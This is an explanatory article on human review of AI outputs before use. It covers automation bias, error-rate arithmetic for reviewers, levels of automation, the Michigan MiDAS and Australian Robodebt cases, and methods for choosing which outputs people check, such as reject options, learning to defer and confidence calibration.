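# Human review of AI outputs before they are used

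## What it means to review an AI output before it is used

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check an AI system's output before it is used. Organisations use AI systems to help decide benefit claims, diagnoses, job applications and loans, and human review is a common safeguard against the systems' mistakes. Reviewers can correct mistakes, add new ones, or have no effect because they approve every output.

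For example, a household insurer might buy a service that scores claims. The service processes the claim form, the photographs and the policy, and returns the label "pay" or "refuse". A policyholder claims for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe. Her policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The service misclassifies the stain in the photograph as an old leak and wrongly returns "refuse".

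In one version of the story, the insurer's payment program acts on the label within seconds, closing the claim and sending a refusal letter. The policyholder is the first person to see the result, when she opens the letter. If the label had been "pay", the same program would have sent the money.

In the other version, the payment program waits and the claim goes into a queue. When a claims handler opens it, the label is at the top of her screen and the documents are underneath, including a plumber's invoice for a split pipe. If she reads the invoice, she changes "refuse" to "pay" and the policyholder gets a new floor. If she only glances at the label and clicks "approve", the same letter goes out as before, but a day later and with her name in the file.

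### The terms

An output is whatever an AI system returns, such as a score, a label, a text, a recommendation or a proposed action. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses the word just as broadly. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A recommendation is therefore an output even when a person makes the final decision.

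The company that supplies the claims service is its provider, and the insurer, which uses the service in its own work, is the deployer. One organisation can be both, for example an insurer that builds its own scoring service and puts it into use under its own name. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to find competent people and organise their oversight.

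Direct use means that another program acts on the output and no person sees it first, as with the instant refusal letter. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output, or each selected output, before it takes effect. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes this as inserting a human between the machine and the outcome of its function in the world. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect by themselves while a person watches and can step in. The insurer would have that arrangement if refusal letters went out automatically while a supervisor followed the day's refusals on a screen and had the power to halt them. A quick way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. In the loop, the claim waits. On the loop, the letter goes. (Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" for people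 who label data or otherwise help to build a model, which is a separate matter.)

The reviewer, here the claims handler, is the person who checks an output before anyone or anything uses it. Other writers call this person the operator, which can be confusing because in the AI Act "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, uses "operator" for a trained person with enough authority to override the system. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on real-time oversight, because a person can then still intervene before the output takes effect.

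Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on automated decision aids, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors that this bias can produce. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, either without checking it against other information or despite that information. The handler who approves the refusal when the plumber's invoice is in the file makes this error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. Suppose the claims service also marks suspicious documents but fails to mark a forged invoice. A handler who would have spotted the forgery unaided may now pay the claim, having taken the missing mark as a sign that the invoice is genuine. In one of Skitka's experiments, participants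 with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while participants without one missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The group with the aid still did better on the task as a whole.

### Where the ideas came from

These concerns are older than present-day AI. In process plants and power networks, engineers moved from controlling equipment by hand to supervisory control, in which automatic controllers run the process and a person watches, adjusts and takes over when something goes wrong. They also graded these arrangements on a ten-level scale by how much the machine does before a person has a say. Skitka recounts that the aviation industry and its regulators also pushed for more automation on the flight deck because human error lay behind many accidents, and that the automation then made new kinds of human error possible. Laux and Ruschemeier cite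 aviation as one of the settings where researchers documented automation bias well before large language models. Automation bias is now the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the difficulty. It is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge began with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. They leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate, so the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

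One of the leftover tasks is monitoring. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought it a more serious problem that the plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it, which she called an impossible task. If the computer takes in more factors, more quickly and by more exact criteria than a person can, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator could judge that.

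She concluded that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must reach them by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

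Bainbridge's operator watched a continuous process, and so was more like a human on the loop than a claims handler who has one file open at a time. Unlike the operator, the handler does not need to retrace the software's calculation, because she can settle the question from the plumber's invoice. Bainbridge's puzzle applies in full when the reviewer has no evidence of her own, for example when her screen shows only a fraud score of 0.83.

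### When review lowers the error rate

Three quantities determine whether review reduces errors. The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer sees every output, then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

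The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the new errors she introduces by changing correct outputs. The formula holds if she replaces every error she catches with the right answer. With two labels she always does, since the only alternative to a wrong "refuse" is "pay". But when the output is a sum of money, a handler may see that a payment of £4,000 is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure, so the true error rate is higher than the formula gives.

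Suppose the claims service is wrong 5% of the time, and the handler catches 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 claims, 500 come with a wrong label. She catches 200 of those and misses 300, but she also spoils 285 of the 9,500 correct labels. The insurer ends up with 585 errors, a rate of 5.85%, compared with 5% without review. If she wrongly changes only 1% of correct outputs, she spoils 95, the total is 395, and the rate falls to 3.95%.

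Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in this example, so a small change in *f* matters a lot. Rearranging the formula shows that review lowers the error rate only if *f* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*), which is about 2.1% when *e* is 5% and *c* is 40%.

The limit on false overrides tightens as the AI improves, so a reviewer who reduces errors when checking a mediocre system can add them when checking a good one, without working any differently. If the more careful handler, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, reviews a service that errs only 1% of the time, she raises the error rate to 1.59%. To bring it below 1%, she would have to wrongly override less than about 0.4% of correct outputs, or catch far more errors.

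A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero. The formula then gives *e* again, the error rate of direct use, even though the insurer has paid for a review. The EDPS likewise concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term it borrows from Wagner, who used it in 2019.

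The approval rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through, is easy for deployers to measure but a poor guide to how well the review works. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves 95% might have stopped every error, or she might have overturned only correct outputs and doubled the error rate to 10%. Someone has to find out which outputs were right to tell these cases apart.

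### When one error costs more than the other

The formula gives every error the same weight, but in practice errors are seldom equally serious. The EDPS contrasts a bank wrongly flagging a genuine payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a missed breast cancer, which may be fatal. It suggests that deployers may tell operators which kind of error to watch for.

In the claims example, a wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a household paying for repairs its insurance should have covered. Suppose half of the 500 wrong labels are wrong refusals and half are wrong payments, and a wrong refusal does five times the harm of a wrong payment. Handler A, with a false override rate of 3%, favours paying. She catches 200 wrong refusals but adds 285 wrong payments. Handler B, at 1%, favours refusing. He catches 200 wrong payments but turns 95 correct payments into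 refusals.

| Per 10,000 claims | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | All errors | Harm (refusal 5, payment 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 250 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Handler A | 50 | 535 | 585 | 785 |
| Handler B | 345 | 50 | 395 | 1,775 |

Compared with using the AI output directly, review by Handler B leads to fewer errors but more harm, while review by Handler A leads to more errors but less harm. The handlers and their leanings are invented, but any factor above about 2.1, not just the factor of five used here, produces this reversal. An insurer that wants to know whether its review step works has to choose such a weight, and its policyholders might well choose a higher one.

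### Purposes other than accuracy

People also want a human in the loop for reasons that error rates don't measure. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for that human. One is to correct plain errors, bias, and generally sound recommendations that don't fit the case at hand. The human may also provide resilience by taking over or shutting the system down when it malfunctions. Other roles are to justify the decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, and provide accountability.

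Accountability means that someone has to answer for the refusal. Naming an employee in the file can achieve this, but it can also shift blame onto someone who had little control over the result. The EDPS warns against using oversight in this way and cites Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and the technological system escapes it.

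Automated decisions raise a concern about dignity because they can overlook individual circumstances and reduce people to data points, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* puts it. On this view, a policyholder has an interest in having someone consider her case, even if that person would reach the same answer as the software. A handler who only glances at the software's label does not satisfy that interest.

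Contestability is the policyholder's ability to dispute the refusal. To do that, she needs reasons she can respond to and someone with the power to change the result. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some right to have important automated decisions reviewed by a human who has final authority over the result.

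An insurer might reasonably keep a review step that slightly raises its error rate if the step gives refused policyholders a real hearing. A very accurate review might still give them no way to argue their case. Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be clear about which role the human is meant to play, and to regulate the whole system of person and machine rather than carelessly adding a human to it. A handler who is there to catch errors needs the documents and time to read them. If she is there to hear objections, she needs the authority to reverse a refusal, and policyholders need a way to reach her.

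## From model output to action, with and without a person

Several small programs handle the label "refuse" after it leaves the claims service and before a letter reaches the policyholder. A person can step in at different points, and how much she can still correct depends on when she does.

### The hand-off

The service returns its result in a fixed format so that another program can read it. For the burst pipe claim, this structured output might have five fields: the claim number, the label "refuse", a confidence score of 0.62, a reason code for slow leaks, and a plain-English comment saying that the photograph is blurred and the stain may be recent.

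The insurer's software first parses the output by separating the text into fields and checking the form of each one. The claim number must exist, the label must be "pay" or "refuse", and the score must be between 0 and 1. These checks catch a garbled output but not a wrong one, because a wrong "refuse" has the same form as a right one. The developers must also decide what the software does when a field is missing. If it treats a missing score as zero, the claim will probably go to a person. If it skips the score check, it may refuse a claim that has no score.

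A rule then turns the output into a decision. The insurer might refuse every claim that has the label "refuse" and a score of at least 0.6. The provider built the score, but the insurer chose the threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, the same output would have gone to a handler. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

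Finally, the program calls other systems, and this is the first step that changes anything for the person concerned. One call closes the claim in the database, and another puts the reason code into a letter template and sends the letter. If the label had been "pay", the call would have gone to the bank. On a social network, the last step might remove a post, and in a benefits office it might change a record and open a debt.

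### What gets lost, and how one error spreads

Information is lost along the way. If the score is well calibrated, about 62% of the outputs with a score of 0.62 are right, so about 38% of refusals like this one are mistakes. But once the rule has run, the claim is marked "refused", and nobody who opens the record later can tell it from a claim that scored 0.99. No program reads the field containing the comment about the blurred photograph, and the plumber's invoice stays in the document store. The letter template has only one sentence for this reason code, which says that the policy does not cover slow leaks, so the letter doesn't tell the policyholder that the service's output was uncertain.

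Other tools use the claims database. A pricing tool might raise the premium at renewal because the house has a slow leak on record. A fraud tool might count the refused claim against the policyholder, and a chatbot might repeat the reason when she rings to complain. If the insurer trains its next scoring model on closed claims, the mistake becomes a training example. A handler who looks at her file a few months later sees a refusal, a higher premium and a raised fraud score. They look like separate warnings, but they all result from the same misread stain.

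Darapaneni and colleagues call this kind of spread a "cross-layer cascade", a failure that starts in one layer of a system and moves into others. Correcting the original record does not correct the copies. To repair them, the insurer has to know which tools read the label and what they did with it. Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording this in an auditable chain from the source data to the effects of each action.

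### Where a person can stand

*Approval before the action.* The handler opens the claim before the letter goes out. AI agents that ask permission before running a command put their users in the same position. The decision can still be changed because nobody has acted on it, but the time spent waiting can't be recovered. A family with a ruined kitchen may wait three weeks for a correct answer. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, reported that a state audit found Michigan's unemployment agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of some 800,000 open fraud investigations by December 2022. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud, but the honest ones went without money while their cases stayed open.

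With a *veto window*, the program prepares the letter at nine in the morning and sends it at five unless someone stops it. Until five, the handler can stop the letter just as she could with prior approval. After that, her position is the same as if the insurer had used the output directly. The weakness is that silence counts as consent, so the letters go out even if she is ill that day or has 400 to get through.

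A supervisor who watches refusals live on a screen can stop further letters from going out, but not those already sent. Live monitoring suits faults that affect many cases at once. She will notice if daily refusals jump from 40 to 400, but a single wrong refusal among the usual 40 won't stand out.

A person can check a random sample of claims after they are closed. With 10,000 claims and an error rate of 5%, a sample of 200 should turn up about 10 of the 500 mistakes. The insurer can reopen those 10 and estimate its overall error rate, but the other 490 mistakes stay uncorrected unless it looks for them. Sampling is more useful for deciding whether to change the system or switch it off, a role that AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls "human-in-command".

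*Hearing appeals.* In an appeal, the policyholder starts the review. A successful appeal can reverse the refusal, but it can't undo the loan she took out for the repairs or the weeks she spent without a kitchen. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because people who receive money by mistake rarely complain. They also depend on the affected person knowing that a decision was made and why.

Some actions are also harder to reverse than others. An insurer can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may have spent it. A social network can restore a removed post about a demonstration, but this achieves little if the demonstration has already happened.

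### The scales of automation

The engineers' ten-level scale comes from a 1978 report on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the person. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a coarser scheme in 2022, with four classes of "action autonomy". In the no-action class, the system cannot act on its output. In the low class it acts if a person agrees, in the medium class it acts unless a person vetoes, and in the high class it acts without human involvement.

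| Level (1978) | What the computer does | Claims example | OECD class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The handler works from the documents alone | None applies |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen offers: pay, pay part, refuse, ask for more evidence | No action |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen offers: pay part, refuse | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "refuse"; the handler writes the letter herself | No action |
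| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | She clicks "approve" and the program sends the letter | Low |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The letter goes at five unless she stops it | Medium |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The letter goes and appears on the supervisor's screen | Medium or high |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The letter goes; staff can look it up | High |
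| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it selects the case for that | The program alerts staff only to refusals that its own rules pick out | High |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people | The letter goes and staff have no say | High |

The two schemes diverge at level 7. The supervisor can veto future letters but not one already sent, so the OECD class is medium for the refusals as a whole and high for a policyholder whose letter has gone out. "Human on the loop" is ambiguous in the same way, because people use it both for a period in which a person can veto an action and for watching the system as it acts.

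The OECD scheme also puts levels 2 to 4 in one class, since the system only informs in all of them. But these levels are very different for a study of automation bias. A handler who sees four options still has to choose one, whereas a handler who sees only the word "refuse" can accept it.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single level. When claims wait in the queue, the claims service is highly automated on the first three functions, because it takes in the documents, interprets the stain and picks "refuse". Implementation is only moderately automated, because the program sends the letter only after the handler clicks.

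A different insurer's software might find the relevant policy clause and the invoice, show both to the handler without any label, and send whichever letter she chooses. Implementation is just as automated as before, but she makes the decision herself. This system is near the bottom of the 1978 scale if judged by who decides, and much higher if judged by who sends the letter. The four-function model can describe both facts at once.

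All three schemes classify systems by what the machine does and when a person may intervene. A system is at level 5, and in the OECD's low class, whether the handler reads the invoice or approves without looking. A deployer can therefore report its level of automation truthfully even if its reviewers catch no errors.

### Two cases of direct use

Governments in Michigan and Australia used software to accuse very large numbers of people of owing money before any official had properly checked. Both systems applied fixed rules to income records rather than using modern machine learning, but they are still evidence of what happens when software acts on a bad output, whatever produced it.

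The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decides whether people qualify for unemployment benefits and whether recipients have committed fraud. It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to the trade magazine Government Technology, and reviewed cases from as far back as 2007. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

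The state later reviewed the fraud findings in two groups. In the first group, which the computer had decided alone, reviewers found that 93% of the findings they checked were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations. Its director still cited the 93% figure in a letter to the state's Auditor General about replacing the system (Dale, 2023).

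The second group was about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified and in which staff had some involvement. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had by then re-examined 14,454 of these cases, upholding 7,582 and overturning 6,872 (47.5%).

The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the drop from 93% to 47.5% is not a reliable measure of the effect of human review. Suppose both groups had started with 93 false suspicions in every 100, and staff had let all seven true ones through. Staff would have had to stop about 87 of the 93 false ones to bring the false share down to 47.5%. It is unlikely that they caught such a high share while still letting thousands of false findings through, so the groups probably differed from the start. The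 real catch rate can't be calculated from these figures, because they cover only the accusations that went ahead, not any suspicions that staff dropped.

In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information. Averaging can make an honest claimant look like a fraud. If she earned $6,000 in the first month of a quarter and then lost her job, the average shows her earning about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when she claimed benefits. Staff had been involved in these cases but had not stopped the error. A reviewer who works from the same averaged figure as the computer has no way to notice the problem.

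Appeals were a poor safeguard too. The state auditor found that the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld. That figure covers only people who appealed, so it is a different measure from the 93%, but it also suggests that the findings were often wrong. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud determinations.

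Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with annual figures. From 2016 the government's system compared the yearly income in tax records with the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the recipient a request for an explanation. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the system spread her yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim.

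Earlier, staff had made more of these enquiries themselves, sometimes by asking employers for pay records. The automated scheme left the checking to the recipient, who in effect had a veto window but might not understand the letter or have the evidence to contest the debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, the 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". An official who approved each debt would have prevented this only by asking for the fortnightly pay records, because repeating the calculation by hand would have produced the same error.

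### How common is direct use today?

The closest thing to a count comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and classifies samples of the requests it receives. Businesses that build Claude into their own software use an application programming interface (API), through which a program sends the request and receives the answer. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on its chat site.

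That figure is now out of date. Anthropic (2026) found that automation still dominated API traffic in November 2025, when office and administrative tasks such as handling email and processing documents had risen to 13% of the total. By February 2026 the automated share had dropped sharply, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Some of the drop may have come from the growth of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which made up a large share of the sample and breaks coding work into many small requests. Anthropic still found API workflows far more likely than chats to consist of a plain instruction with little need for a human in the loop. Sales outreach, which includes drafting cold emails, had at least doubled its share in three months, as had automated trading and market monitoring.

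Automation in this sense is also broader than direct use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a session as automated if the user asks for a whole task with little or no further input, or if the exchange is a feedback loop, such as when the user asks for an email and then for a more casual version. In a feedback loop, a person reads the output. Even after a single instruction, a salesperson might check every cold email before sending it, and the transcript would not show this. The 77% therefore measures how completely one company's customers delegated tasks in 2025. The share of outputs used without anyone reading them first could have been much lower.

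The June data show people being less involved when the tool makes that easy. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

### The case for direct use

Sometimes a person is too slow to review an output before it is used. A bank has to accept or decline a card payment while the customer stands at the till, and a spam filter that waited for a person's approval would delay all the genuine mail.

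Review also costs money. If a handler spends four minutes on each of 10,000 claims, at £25 an hour, the insurer pays about £16,700. The more careful of the handlers described earlier cuts the errors from 500 to 395, so each error avoided costs about £159. That is a low price for preventing the wrongful refusal of a claim for a kitchen, but a high one for preventing a misfiled email. If the service is already so accurate that her review adds errors, the insurer would get better results without paying for it.

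AI can produce too much output for people to review in full. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work, which moves them from approving outputs to overseeing them. Anthropic is an extreme case and also sells the agents, but any organisation whose AI output grows faster than its staff will have the same problem.

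Another argument is consistency. Two handlers may treat identical claims differently, for example because one leans towards paying and the other towards refusing, whereas a fixed rule gives the same result every time. That makes the rule easier to test, but the rule also repeats any mistake in every case it covers, which is how a single averaging formula could produce false debts on such a scale. Language models are less consistent than fixed rules because they can give different answers to the same question.

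Doing without a person looks riskiest on long tasks. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, Claude succeeded at about 60% of API tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Success fell to 50% at around 3.5 hours on the API but at around 19 hours in chat, a difference Anthropic attributed to users correcting the model as it worked. The gap is only a rough indication of how much those corrections help, because people may bring different tasks to the two products, Claude itself judged the success, and newer models may do better.

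Direct use is easiest to defend when an error does little harm and the person affected can see and reverse it, as when software puts a photograph in the wrong album. In the claims service, direct use is easier to defend for some outputs than for others. The insurer could immediately pay the claims labelled "pay", accept that some money paid in error will be hard to recover, and have its handlers review only the refusals.

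## Choosing which outputs a person sees

Most services that use human review check only some of their outputs, because they produce more than their staff can read. An insurer, for example, might pay every claim the system labels "pay" and have its handlers check only the refusals. It can also choose cases by how confident the system is, by how much is at stake, at random, or when the person affected asks for a review.

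A confidence rule sends the handler every claim with a score below some threshold. A stakes rule might send her every refusal above £5,000, whatever the score. Auditors can easily check a stakes rule, and it still works if the scores are worthless, but handlers spend much of their time on large claims that the service got right. A random sample depends on neither the score nor the stakes.

Requests for human review are useful because policyholders know things the service doesn't, such as when a pipe burst. If the service wrongly refuses 100 claims and rightly refuses 1,900, and 40% of people with a wrong refusal ask for a person, compared with 5% of the others, the handler receives 135 requests. Of these, 40 (about 30%) concern a wrong refusal, compared with 5% if she opened refusals at random. But 60 wrongly refused households never ask, perhaps because they believe the refusal letter, so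 the insurer can't rely on requests alone.

### When a review pays for itself

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input, which engineers call the reject option. In the simplest version, an error carries a penalty of 1, declining carries a smaller penalty, and the system declines whenever its chance of being wrong is at least that smaller penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.2 penalty for declining, where the system uses a label only if its probability is above 80% and treats probabilities of 88% and 96% the same.

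This version sets a fixed penalty for declining and leaves out what happens to the case afterward. A claims handler will miss some errors, so the insurer also has to include *c*, the share of errors she catches. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *R* the cost of a review.

expected loss from direct use = *qL*

expected loss with review = *R* + *q*(1 − *c*)*L*

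Review pays when the expected loss it avoids, *qcL*, is greater than its cost, *R*. In other words, it pays when:

*q* > *R* / (*cL*)

In one example, an error costs £200, a review costs £4 (including the cost of the delay) and the handler catches 60% of errors. Review then saves money on average when the chance of error is above 4 / (0.6 × 200), or 3.3%. If she caught every error, the threshold would be 2%. The formula leaves out correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If she does this to 1% of them, and each mistake also costs £200, the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 4.9%.

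The chance of error at which review pays depends on *L*, the cost of an error. Review pays above a 0.33% chance if an error would cost £2,000, but only above 33% if it would cost £20. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in this general form, with a cost that varies from case to case.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to do something about the error, and ranks outputs by the chance of error, its impact, the cost of review and whether stepping in would help. In a benchmark test where reviewers could see 20% of outputs, this ranking reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

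The share of errors that reviewers catch can determine whether review is worthwhile at all. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a cost-based rule for content moderation in which a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. If they caught only 60%, review would never be worth its cost, because an output's chance of being wrong would have to exceed 100% to justify it.

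### Fitting the queue to the staff

If the insurer's service returns 10,000 outputs a day and 12% of them fall below the confidence threshold, handlers have 1,200 claims to review. At two minutes each, that is 40 hours of work a day, or five people working eight hours without a break.

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. An insurer with 1,200 claims that each need two minutes of review needs 40 hours of reviewers' time. If it has three handlers who can each review for six hours, it has 18 hours, or 45% of what it needs. It can leave 660 claims unreviewed, or it can give each claim 54 seconds and accept that handlers will catch fewer errors.

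If the insurer keeps the two minutes, it should rank the claims by the expected loss that review would avoid and take the top 540. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a similar, earlier method, which minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected cases under a set limit. But by the insurer's own figures, reviewing the other 660 claims would also have saved more than it cost. Leaving them out is a staffing decision, and the insurer could hire more handlers.

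The insurer also has to decide what happens when volumes change. After a hard frost, burst pipes might double the number of claims, and with a fixed threshold the review queue would double too. If the insurer fixes the number of reviews instead, the queue stays the same length, but riskier outputs are used without review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises deployers to state the expected number of cases sent to human review as well as a percentage.

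### Learning to defer

Chow's rule does not account for which cases people are good at. Suppose the service is right 70% of the time on both blurred photographs of water damage and valuations of antique jewellery, while handlers are right 95% of the time on the photographs but only 60% on the jewellery. A confidence rule treats the two kinds of claim alike, although replacing the service's answers with the handlers' would reduce errors on the photographs but increase them on the jewellery.

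In learning to defer, developers train the system on people's past decisions as well as on the right answers, so that it learns where the person does better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared this with a system that learned only when to reject. Learning to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary model working alone.

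Developers want to minimise the number of mistakes that the system and the person make together, but that number changes in jumps, and standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, but a badly chosen one can lead to the wrong deferral policy. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found a surrogate that is "consistent", meaning that as training brings it to its minimum, the system's choices approach the best possible ones.

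Work from 2026 extends the method to several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the probability of each label and, separately, each expert's chance of being right. It proves that if all these estimates are good, the deferral decisions will be too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a fee for each expert, so a system could weigh a cheap general handler against an expensive jewellery specialist. Bachar and colleagues distinguish doubt caused by missing evidence from doubt caused by gaps in the guidelines. Their system sends cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and uses cases that the guidelines don't cover to update the guidelines.

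Another recent approach updates its estimates of error as reviews come in. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested it on the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A language model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy. The method groups similar changes and estimates the chance of error from how often clinicians have overturned the same kind of decision. A starting estimate counts as four extra reviews, which limits the effect of the first few real ones. If the starting estimate is 20% and clinicians have overturned 6 of 16 decisions, the new estimate is (6 + 4 × 0.2) / (16 + 4), or 34%.

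In a simulation of one selection method, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients before the share of all patients with an uncorrected mistake fell to 5%. Selecting by the model's stated confidence required reviewing 62.2%, and random selection required 81.9%. A perfect selector, which picked only patients with mistakes, required 29.8%. The first method worked because the mistakes were concentrated. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors. The simulation treated every clinician's answer as correct, so the percentages would be higher if reviewers missed mistakes.

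### When confidence does not match accuracy

Chow's rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that outputs with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the scores contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The insurer would have one threshold for "pay" and another for "refuse".

Language models tend to overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, how likely their answers were to be right. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. This nine-point gap is large compared with the insurer's review threshold, a 3.3% chance of error. The insurer would use an output with a stated confidence of 98% without review, but if that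 figure were nine points too high, the real chance of error would be 11%.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a threshold that suits one kind of case may be wrong for another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same pattern in four models that recommended products. The models were underconfident about films, where at most 2.7% of their recommendations were hallucinations, and overconfident about toys, where about half or more were. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found confidence less reliable outside English, so if a policyholder writes in another language and the service gets her claim wrong, the claim may be less likely to reach a handler.

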